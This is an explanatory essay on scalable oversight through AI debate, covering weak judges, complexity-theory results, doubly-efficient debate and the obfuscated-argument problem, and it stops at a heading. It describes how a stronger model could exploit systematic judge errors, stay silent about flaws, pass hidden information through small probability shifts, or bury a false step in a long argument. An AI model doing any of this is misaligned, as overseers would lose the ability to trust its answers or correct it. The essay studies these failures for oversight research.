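# Can weaker AI agents resolve disputes raised by stronger ones that have more time to argue?

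## What does the question ask?

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. The problem comes from how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Sometimes another AI model does the rating. Either way, the rater must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and such a rater is hard to find once the model knows more than its supervisors do. In a 2018 proposal, two strong AI systems instead argue over an answer, and a weaker party rules on the argument. It is still unclear whether anyone should rely on those rulings, especially when the stronger systems have plenty of time to prepare and speak.

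The same problem arises in an office. Ruth and Karl are strong programmers, and Sam is their junior colleague. Ruth has written a function that books theatre seats. It checks whether a seat is free and, if so, writes the customer's name against it. Karl says the function has a bug, because two customers who click at the same time can both find the seat free and both get it. Ruth says this cannot happen, because the database library locks the seat until the booking is complete. Sam has to decide whether to ship the code. He can read simple code, but he would not have thought of two simultaneous clicks, and he does not know how the library handles locks.

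### Why approval stops working

Without Karl, Ruth hands in functions, Sam passes or rejects them, and Ruth earns a bonus for every pass. While Sam can spot the bugs, the bonus rewards working code. Once Ruth's code becomes too hard for him to check, the bonus rewards any code in which he finds no bug. That code often works, but when it doesn't, Ruth has the advantage of being the better programmer and knowing that she is.

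Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares a model trained by a weaker judge to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher, and who may learn to give answers that earn high marks even when the student knows they are wrong. Let R* be the reward that correct answers deserve and R the reward that a fallible judge gives. Random mistakes by the judge mostly add noise, but if the mistakes are systematic, a capable enough model can learn to predict the difference R − R*, and training on R then rewards it for giving wrong answers that the judge scores too highly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in AI-written research, optimisation concentrates the errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. So a reviewer's error rate on ordinary work can badly understate the error rate on work that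 an AI produced to please that reviewer.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) already argued for looking beyond approval, because asking people which behaviours are safe works only if they recognise good behaviour when they see it. The authors doubted that anyone would be able to do this for an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots, for example. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the problem more abstractly, as a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. People who cannot compute the function still have to design training that teaches it to the model and check that the model learned it.

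One reason to have a weaker AI do the judging instead of a person is that developers may have little choice. In 2026 Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, wrote on behalf of a Google DeepMind alignment team that they expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model as the rater.) A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and people cannot quickly judge that much text. Programs cannot check qualities such as whether code is easy to maintain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton envisage people writing the rules of the debate and auditing the results, while a weaker model does the day-to-day judging of a stronger one. If they are right about where training is heading, developers will rely on such rulings whether or not anyone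 has shown them to be reliable.

### Levels, judges and debaters

Rank AI agents by capability and call two neighbouring ranks level n and level n+1. Agents at level n+1 can do or know things that agents at level n cannot. Sam is at level n, Ruth and Karl at level n+1. The numbering leaves open how large the step is and what it consists of. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists both as open problems: how to model "more capable" when a series of AI models supervises ever more capable ones, and whether some ways of being more capable would doom the whole scheme. (Complexity theorists also speak of levels, in what they call the polynomial hierarchy. Those levels rank problems by difficulty, whereas the levels here rank agents.)

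Experimenters have created the capability gap, the difference in ability between judge and debaters, in several ways. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, list the usual methods: hide a text from the judge, use a larger model for the debaters, or let only the debaters reason step by step. They add another, which is to give only the debaters a calculator. These gaps call for different remedies. If Karl's only advantage is a server log that Sam has not seen, he can show it to Sam. If Karl understands how simultaneous processes interfere and Sam does not, no document will close the gap, and Karl has to find a form of the argument that Sam can follow.

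The gap can also be measured. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the share of problems each model solves on its own. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%. On programming-contest problems, the larger debater in one pair of Qwen models solved 73.7% and the smaller judge solved 65.2%. Either pair could be described as level n+1 and level n, but the Opus judge solves less than half as many problems as its debater, while the Qwen judge solves nearly as many.

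The judge is the agent that rules on the dispute, here the weaker party. It may be a person or what *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls a weaker, trusted model. In a debate, two stronger agents, called debaters, argue opposite sides and the judge picks the winner. Each debater is rewarded for winning.

OpenAI explained the idea with an example about choosing a holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the judge can assess. In the same way, Ruth can say that the library has locked seats properly since version 4, and Karl can reply that the theatre's server still runs version 3. Sam can look up the version number even though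 he cannot follow the theory of locks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has a very similar example, in which a dispute about a complex set of code changes narrows to which version of a library is in production, and the judge settles it without understanding the rest.

Some debates give the two sides unequal roles, with a proposer who gives an answer and a critic who attacks it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic attacks whether or not the answer is right, much as a lawyer argues a client's case, and they accept that it may lie. Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic inspect the answer and decide whether to agree with it. If Karl has to object to every answer, Sam can learn only from the details of his objection, but if Karl was free to agree, the fact that he objected is also some evidence that the answer is wrong.

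Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one strong agent argues for an answer unopposed. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF, with an even chance that the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this baseline is too weak. Judges may do better in debate only because they hear both sides, whereas in this kind of consultancy they hear just the wrong side half the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore use an open consultancy, where the agent produces its own answer and then defends it, so it never has to argue for an answer it would not have given.

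### Who is arguing with whom

"A dispute raised by level n+1" can describe two different situations. In one, two level n+1 agents disagree with each other, as Ruth and Karl do. Each can check the other's claims and has a motive to expose a false one. Sam's weakness matters less here because he can rely on each of them to examine the other's claims.

In the other case, a single level n+1 agent challenges an answer or a ruling, and no other agent at its level argues back. Suppose Sam reviewed the booking function last week and passed it, Ruth has since left the company, and Karl now tells Sam that his decision was wrong. Sam must weigh an argument he can barely follow against his own decision, with nobody to tell him whether Karl has skipped a step. This has the structure of consultancy. An organisation can improve on it by assigning another strong programmer to defend Sam's ruling, which turns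 the appeal into a debate but takes up a second expert's time.

Disputes between equals also vary in whether the debaters believe what they argue. Many experiments assign the positions, so one debater has to defend an answer it might never have chosen. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out that defending an incorrect answer is not necessarily lying, since a liar also has to believe that the claim is false. A debater who sincerely holds the wrong view may be harder or easier to catch than one who is making things up, and experiments with assigned positions can't show which.

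Both situations assume that somebody raises a dispute. If Karl sees the bug and keeps quiet, Sam has nothing to rule on. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes this risk for debate, where a debater that could find the decisive counterargument may avoid doing so, and the debate then reaches a wrong conclusion. Even a judge that is excellent at resolving disputes can therefore miss every error that the stronger agents choose not to raise.

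### What would count as resolving a dispute

The lowest standard is that the judge is right more often after the argument than it would be alone. Researchers measure this by judge accuracy, the share of disputes in which the verdict matches the known correct answer. In OpenAI's first experiment, the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater each declared which digit they were arguing for and then took turns choosing the pixels.

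Accuracy has a weakness as a standard: a judge can score well without supervising anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly protocol in which the AI picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. In their check on school arithmetic problems, their model chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score very well. Sam would do equally well by always siding with Karl, as long as Karl stays honest.

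A more demanding standard requires that truthful play win when both sides play their best. In game theory, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own. In Anthropic's account, the hope is that the only equilibrium of such a game is for the model to perform as well as it can. That hope depends on the premise, which *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* calls the core of debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

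Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure for this standard, which they call the agent score difference:

log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that one. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate hearings. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. In this example the judge leans towards whichever answer it hears argued, but the agent still does slightly better by being honest. If the difference is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer the truth, and if it is negative, the agent does better by lying.

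The complexity theory of debate shows how far a weak judge could get with ideal debaters. But OpenAI conceded in its proposal that training agents against copies of themselves does not guarantee optimal play, so a weak judge could still reach poor verdicts in practice.

The last standard is that the verdicts are good enough to train on, and for this the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose Sam is right in 95 disputes out of 100, and in the other five he believed someone who cited a version number that he did not look up. He is very useful as a second reviewer. Now suppose his verdicts set Ruth's bonus for a thousand rounds. Ruth learns to cite version numbers, and the 95%, measured before she learned this, no longer describes Sam's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues also note that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting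 a right one only denies it a reward it had earned.

A study can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, showing that the judge got better does not show that debaters do better by being honest or that the reward is safe to optimise. Even a good training signal would not be enough for a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the agent will not become much less honest in deployment, and that the setting tolerates some errors.

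### More time for what, and for whom

"More time to argue" covers three budgets. Thinking time is the computation a debater does in private before it speaks, such as Karl's night alone with the source code. Speaking time is the number of turns a debater gets and how much text it may show the judge, which for Karl is the length of his memo to Sam. The judge's budget is how much the judge can read, compute or check before ruling. Sam's depends on whether he has ten minutes or a week, and whether he has a spare server on which to try two simultaneous bookings.

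Experimenters set these budgets separately. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's training runs, the critic could reason in hidden text with no length limit, but the experimenters capped the length of the critique shown to the judge. In OpenAI's digit experiment, the debaters could see the whole image but could show the judge only six pixels between them.

It also matters who gets the extra time. If both programmers study for a night, both will make better cases, and Sam gains only if preparation helps the true side more than the false one. If only Karl studies, he might find the real bug, or a spurious one that Ruth cannot refute before the meeting ends. Unequal thinking time is not always a flaw, though. According to AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, prover-estimator debate, a recent protocol with theoretical guarantees, relies on one player having more computing power than the other by a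 certain factor.

Extra speaking time lets both sides narrow the dispute to a version number, but they can just as easily use it to bury that number in a long text. If only one side gets the extra time, the debate becomes more like consultancy. In either case, if the speeches get longer but the judge's budget doesn't, Sam has to rule on whatever part he managed to read. If Sam got a week and a spare server instead, he could run the test himself and would hardly need Ruth or Karl. The question is therefore hardest when the debaters get more time to think and speak but the judge's budget stays the same.

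Giving the judge a larger budget can also make lying harder directly. In an informal game at OpenAI, two people who could see a photograph argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, while a judge who could not see it was free to ask questions. The organisers usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask them, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie on the spot is hard.

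## How can a weak judge settle what it could not decide alone?

Ruth and Karl also disagree about how many seats the theatre's chain left unsold last season. Ruth says 312, and Karl says 311. A program handled the chain's 1,048,576 booking requests in order, giving each customer the best seat still free on the chosen night. Sam knows this rule and can work through one request by hand in about a minute, so the whole season would take him about two years without sleep.

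So Sam asks Ruth and Karl each for the seating plan as it stood after request 524,288, the halfway point. If the two plans match, whatever made the totals differ must have happened later, and Sam can ignore the first half. (If they differ, he ignores the second half instead, because the disagreement began earlier.) Suppose they match. Ruth and Karl then agree on the plan before the remaining 524,288 requests and disagree on the plan after them. Sam asks for the plan at the middle of those requests, drops another half, and repeats the process. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, one request remains after 20 halvings. Say it is number 701,442. Both agree that seat H14 was free just before it. Karl says the customer got H14, and Ruth says the program rejected the request. Sam looks up the request, sees that it asked for a single seat that night, applies the rule and decides for Karl.

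Sam has found out only that Ruth is wrong about one request. He infers the total of 311 from this by assuming that at least one of the two has told the truth at every stage. If neither has, they may have agreed on a false plan along the way, and the real number of unsold seats could be 290.

The method also needs precise claims. If Karl could say that the house was "about half full" at the midpoint, Sam could not tell whether Karl and Ruth agreed, and would not know which half to drop. Karl and Ruth must also stand by what they have said. In OpenAI's digit experiment, the judge was 88.9% accurate when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4% accurate when the liar could leave the digit open and adapt the story as the pixels appeared.

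Sam also has to be right about the one request he checks, and high average accuracy doesn't ensure that when his opponent picks the request. If he handles 99,999 requests out of 100,000 correctly, he would still get about ten wrong in a season of a million. A liar who knows which ones they are can put the lie there and tell the truth everywhere else.

Computer scientists developed this method for cloud computing before anyone proposed it for AI. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a weak computer, the client, that delegates work to several powerful servers it has no particular reason to trust. Their protocol gives the client the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, and it needs only logarithmically many rounds, like Sam's 20 rounds for a million requests. It uses hashes, short fingerprints of large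 files, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. The client can compare the hashes of two huge records instead of reading the records, and Sam could compare season-long seating plans the same way instead of checking them seat by seat. The three built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on live clouds. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its name.

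A client can hope to find an honest server by renting from competing firms, since an honest server only has to run the program. AI debaters, however, have to be trained to be honest.

### The debate game

In 2018, OpenAI proposed a game for that training. Two agents take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the human judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Neither agent has to lie in this version, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

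The debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. In the holiday example, the agent that recommended Alaska cannot answer the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, because switching counts as defeat. The full case for Alaska may be an enormous tree of points, objections and replies, but the judge sees only one path through it, with an opponent choosing every second turn. A debater therefore needs to expose only one flaw, rather than answer everything the other side said. OpenAI compared debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two champions play on from that position, the novice can count the score at the end.

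All of this depends on the claim, central to OpenAI's proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The informal game with the hidden photograph suggests why this might be true. The honest debater says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, has to call it a blade of grass. The honest debater points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the facts around it, and each new lie told to defend it gives the honest debater something else to attack, until they disagree about one pixel and the honest debater reveals it. A photograph contains many such facts, but on a question with few facts that the judge can check, the liar is under much less pressure. OpenAI accepted that experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

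### What each extra round adds

The argument that a judge could supervise agents far beyond its own ability comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. OpenAI replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. Its number of steps can grow like n² or n³ with the length n of the question, but not like 2ⁿ. For a question 100 symbols long, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number.

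The problems that such a judge can solve alone form the class P. Suppose the judge, Sam, has one adviser, Ruth, and must seat 500 guests at a dinner so that no two enemies share a table. He might search for years for a plan, but if Ruth gives him one, he can check it table by table. Problems whose yes answers have proofs that the judge can check form the class NP. But if Ruth says that no plan exists, she may have no short proof, and then Sam can't tell whether she is right or just failed to find a plan.

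A second agent who may reply makes the judge more powerful. Consider this formula, in which each letter stands for 0 or 1:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x = 1 or y = 1) and (y ≠ z)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the formula means that there is an x such that, whatever y is, some z makes both conditions true. Ruth says this is true and Karl says it is false. They play it as a game in which Ruth chooses values for x and z, the letters that follow an ∃, and Karl chooses a value for y, the letter that follows the ∀.

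If Ruth opens with x = 0, Karl replies y = 0, the first condition fails, and she loses whatever z she picks. If she opens with x = 1, the first condition holds whatever Karl does. He can only try to make the second condition fail, but Ruth sees his y before she picks z, so she picks the other digit. She can win against either reply, which is what it means for the formula to be true. Sam only has to check the two conditions using the three digits they chose. He looks at one of eight possible games and doesn't need to work out why x = 1 was the right opening.

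Now suppose Ruth has to choose z at the start, together with x. The formula becomes ∃x ∃z ∀y, which is false, because Karl can always set y equal to z. Ruth's last reply made the difference. Each further exchange adds another quantifier, as the symbols ∃ and ∀ are called, and moves the game up a ladder of problem classes:

| Moves before the judge rules | Question that perfect play answers | Class |
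|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| a number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. OpenAI proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play, in a debate with polynomially many moves, gives the right answer. Most of the mathematics is older. The idea of all-powerful parties convincing a polynomial-time judge goes back to 1981 work on "alternating" machines, according to Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but very few complexity theorists doubt it.

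Halving is also a game of this kind. In OpenAI's version, one debater states what holds at the midpoint and the other chooses which half to dispute. This works for counting as well as for sequences of steps. Suppose Ruth states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰⁰ and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. Subtraction gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Karl picks a half to dispute. Ruth then splits that half in the same way. After 200 rounds a single number is left, and the judge, who until then has only added and subtracted, tests whether it is prime.

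### What perfect play hides

The judge can easily handle two hundred rounds and one test, but Ruth needs to know how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰. The best algorithm that OpenAI cited would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or about 40,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion operations a second. The theorem assumes she already has the answer, because it puts no limit on what the debaters can compute.

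Suppose Ruth can't count the primes in a large range but has found the correct total in a reference book. Karl disputes it. The rules now require her to state the number for the lower half, which the book doesn't give. She guesses and gets it wrong, and since the total was right, her numbers for both halves are now wrong. Karl can't count primes in ranges this large either, but he doesn't need to, because whichever half he picks, her number for it is false. As Ruth keeps guessing, the ranges shrink until Karl can do the counting himself. By then she is very likely defending a number he can show to be false, so she loses the debate even though her original total was correct.

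OpenAI called its results analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. A theorem about perfect players does not guarantee that the truthful side will win when two real debaters have a fixed amount of time, even if both have the same amount.

### When the truthful side has limited time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the requirement so that the truthful debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The judge must use much less computation than the truthful debater. The scheme is "doubly efficient" because it limits the computation required of both the truthful debater and the judge.

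The model also gives the parties an oracle, a box that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. Here it stands for human judgement. If each booking request comes with a note, such as "somewhere my father can hear", the right seat depends on how a sensible person would read the note, and no formula can replace that reading. The debaters consult the oracle by predicting, from their training, what people would say, whereas the judge asks an actual person. The judge's questions therefore take up people's time, so their number needs to be kept small.

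A judge does not always need two debaters. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted adviser, under repeated questioning, can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE. But his proof needs the whole computation in explicit mathematical form, so it fails when the computation consults an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a case where the answer depends on every oracle reply being correct. With one adviser, the judge would have to check every reply, but a second debater who has also followed the computation can point to a false one.

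The simplest of the 2023 protocols uses this directly. Ruth writes out the whole computation, one line per step. Karl either accepts it or names a line that he says is wrong. The judge reads that line and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks whether it follows. If it doesn't, Karl wins, and otherwise Ruth wins. For a computation of T steps with oracle questions of length l, the costs are as follows, where O(·) means "at most proportional to":

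- truthful debater: O(T log T) time
- judge: O(l log T) time
- questions to the human: O(1), a fixed number that does not grow with T

Reading selected lines like this is part of a technique called cross-examination, which also lets the parties question separate copies of a debater that cannot see each other's replies. Without cross-examination, the debate uses halving instead. The judge's time then grows with the size of the records it has to inspect, which for Sam are the seating plans, but the number of questions to a human does not.

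The result holds even when the liar has exponentially more computing power than the truthful side. To see why, suppose Ruth's final answer is false. If every line of her account followed correctly from the lines before it, the answer would be true, so at least one line must be wrong. Karl finds it by running the computation once. Ruth can use her extra power to choose which false account to write, but every false account contains a false line. Extra thinking time therefore doesn't help her, as long as Karl has enough time to run the computation himself. Chen and colleagues list equal computing ability among the assumptions that debate needs, but this theorem requires only that the truthful side can run the computation once.

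The judge can settle a dispute by reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge must inspect. For a computation laid out as a circuit of s simple logic gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. A circuit with 1,048,576 gates therefore needs 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed gate and 3 give its claimed output and its two inputs. The result returns to the assumption of all-powerful debaters, so it measures only what the judge must read, not what the debaters must know.

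### When people disagree about a step

People can read the same note differently, so the main theorem of the 2023 paper treats human answers as random. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Ruth does the review and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method. She must state the probability that a human rater will agree that the study is flawed, say 3/4. Karl can accept her figure or stop the debate there. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to raters. Ruth wins if close to three quarters of them agree with her, and otherwise Karl wins. If Karl accepts the figure, random numbers from both debaters determine the step's outcome, with the probability Ruth stated, so that she cannot pick the outcomes she likes.

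Small errors can add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the procedure is to them. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the raters' chance of saying yes by up to some amount on every question changes the chance of a final yes by less than K times that amount. A procedure that accepts a seating plan only when raters approve all 1,048,576 seats is extremely sensitive. If raters who were certain to approve each seat instead wrongly reject it once in 1,048,576 times, the chance that they approve the whole plan falls to about 37%.

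For a K-Lipschitz procedure, the truthful side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring this arbitrarily close to 1. The judge asks a number of questions proportional to K², which saves work only when K is well below the square root of T (about 1,000 for a million steps).

The number of questions the judge must ask doesn't grow as the computation gets longer, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because it has to detect an error of one part in 600. Sam could not collect that many. Proofs like this are rarely written to keep constants small, though, and a working version would presumably use far fewer answers.

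The tolerance also leaves room for manipulation that does not affect the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed the same protocol and showed that a debater can shift its stated probabilities by amounts too small to make it lose. These shifts can carry information about something the judge was never asked to assess, and their total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In an ordinary argument, a debater has the same freedom when choosing which true facts to mention and in what order. Karl could be right about request 701,442 and still present his case in a way that makes Sam distrust Ruth's other work. Holland and colleagues added a check for deviations that persist across rounds, which reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

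### What the theorem assumes

The 2023 results hold under these conditions:

- All parties have the same written procedure for answering the question, or at least one for checking an answer that a debater proposes.
- The procedure takes a polynomial number of steps, and a patient person could have checked every one of them.
- The debaters can accurately predict how people would answer any question that comes up in it.
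- The human answer to a single step is correct by definition. If people vary, the correct figure is the share who say yes, and K must be small.
- Where the protocol uses cross-examination, the judge can read selected parts of the record, and copies of a debater cannot communicate.
- At least one debater plays the truthful strategy.

An ordinary question, such as whether the theatre should raise its prices, may have no written procedure for answering it. If Ruth says regular customers will drift away and Karl says they will barely notice, Karl has no line of a procedure to point to. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras partly allow for this by letting a debater propose a plan for answering the question, with a justification for each step, so that the debate can be about whether the plan is sound. But a person must still be able, in principle, to check the whole justification. Chen and colleagues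 list as an open problem the case where the judge doesn't even have a description of the computation. The theorem covers Sam only when Sam has a procedure but too little time to follow it, and a step from capability level n to level n+1 can easily leave Sam with no procedure at all.

The condition on the judge fails just as clearly. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which OpenAI listed among its reasons to worry. Treating judges' answers as random does not correct a prejudice they share. If 80% of raters wrongly think that a study is flawed, 80% counts as the right figure in the model, and a debater who says the study is sound loses. In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that is simply wrong on some questions. A liar with far more computing power would have a strong reason to look for those questions,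 so the extra power, which does not help it in the theorem, could help it here.

Many ordinary arguments also have no single faulty step. The case that prices will rise might consist of 50 weak considerations that together make a rise likely. OpenAI suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its author overstated it, but also noted that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Chen and colleagues show that the judge can sometimes do without a second debater when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and would survive a few mistakes. If the answer stays the same even when 1% of the oracle replies are wrong, their judge checks 200 replies at random. If more than 1% of the replies are false, the probability that the judge misses every false one is at most about 14%. Cryptographic techniques stop the adviser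 from changing its record after seeing which replies the judge picked. This method also needs a written procedure, and it fails for conclusions that depend on one delicate point.

Some disputes in plain language come close to meeting the conditions. OpenAI imagined a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to whether one statement about "left adjoints" follows from three others they both accept. The judge can check that inference without knowing what a left adjoint is, much as Sam can look up a version number without understanding locks. Both disputes use ordinary words, but each has a chain of explicit steps that ends in one the judge can check reliably.

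The condition that a person could have checked every step may be the hardest to meet as AI systems improve, because a strong enough system might reach correct answers that no written argument of manageable length can support. The 2018 game could in principle handle arguments of exponential length, but only if the debaters have unlimited time. With realistic debaters, a dishonest one may quickly produce an argument that the honest one would need exponential time to refute. This is the obfuscated argument problem, which prover-estimator debate tries to solve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether there is a middle ground in which the honest side always has a feasible strategy even though no person could have checked the whole argument.

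## What if nobody can find the flaw in a long argument?

Researchers ran into this problem when people debated physics questions. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of OpenAI's debate protocol with human debaters and judges. The questions involved things like an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a test of attention and critical reasoning but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the harder debate questions would be too hard for them.

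The dishonest debaters often gained an advantage by giving a long argument made of plausible steps, at least one of which had to be false. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater could truthfully tell the judge only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

Geoffrey Irving, lead author of OpenAI's 2018 proposal, and others had warned years earlier that the best reply in a debate might take too much computation to find. The physics debates showed that people could deliberately make the best reply this hard to find, using ordinary language. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they were studying.

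### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose Ruth tells Sam that the booking program never sells a seat twice, and supports this with a 100-step argument that fails if any step is false. Ruth and Karl both know the conclusion is false, because they once saw the program sell seat H14 to two customers. They have never managed to reproduce the double sale, so neither knows which step is wrong. Sam wasn't there and has only Karl's word that it happened.

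If Sam checks one step at random, he finds the error 1% of the time. He would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance of finding it. He learns very little from a step that passes, because a flawed argument passes a single check 99 times out of 100 and a sound one passes every time. If Sam first gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound, one passed check should raise that to about 50.3%, and 50 passed checks to only 67%.

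Now suppose the program works, all 100 steps are true, and Karl is the one lying. He says there must be a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it. Sam again sees a long argument, an objection that doesn't name a step, and steps that hold up whenever he checks them. If he tends to trust long arguments, Ruth can win with false ones, but if he tends to distrust them, Karl can defeat true ones.

Halving the argument doesn't help here, because at each split Karl has to guess which half contains the flaw. In the dispute about unsold seats, he could work out the seating plan at the midpoint and so tell which half contained Ruth's mistake. An argument of 128 steps takes seven halvings, so his chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 128, the same as if he picked one step at random.

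Honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Barnes and Christiano show two that were less than half written out, and each already had about 30 claims. The two sides hardly disagreed at the ends of the branches, where the largest gap was between calling something almost 100% certain and calling it 96% certain. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

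Random checks like those of Chen and colleagues work only when a conclusion would still hold despite a few errors in the argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument if it is robust in this way or short enough to search for flaws. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

### How to hide a flaw from yourself

Their mathematical example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A liar claiming that it has no prime factors picks a number X, then claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. At least one of these two claims must be false, but if the liar chooses X well, neither debater can tell which. An honest debater who could reliably tell could factor RSA-2048.

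The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test is reliable, but the liar can reply that the proof must also contain a wrong step, without saying which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this reply would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find the factors. They saw no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments.

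They also give a general recipe for building such an argument. Suppose Ruth must defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first one is. She can then split each claim again using new statements that nobody is sure about. To defend A, for instance, she picks a statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if that claim is true, then A". After two rounds of splitting there are four claims, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After seven rounds there are 128. Ruth doesn't know which claim is false either, so questioning her won't reveal it.

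Extra ability can therefore help the wrong side. A debater that can write 10,000 plausible steps instead of 100 cuts the chance of a random check finding the flaw from 1% to 0.01%. Karl may now be a better programmer and more certain than ever that the code is unsafe, but if his certainty comes from having seen a lot of similar code, it doesn't tell him which of Ruth's steps is false. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson in small steps in a reasonable time. An AI that has learned its own concepts from data could have the same difficulty.

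Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because a debater writes out the whole argument. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can take far too many steps when a person has to be able to judge each one. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, which lets a liar obfuscate. Barnes and Christiano think that if the debaters have polynomial computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those with a written proof that a polynomial-time judge can check using random choices. PSPACE, the class in OpenAI's theorem, is believed to be much larger.

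### Changing the rules

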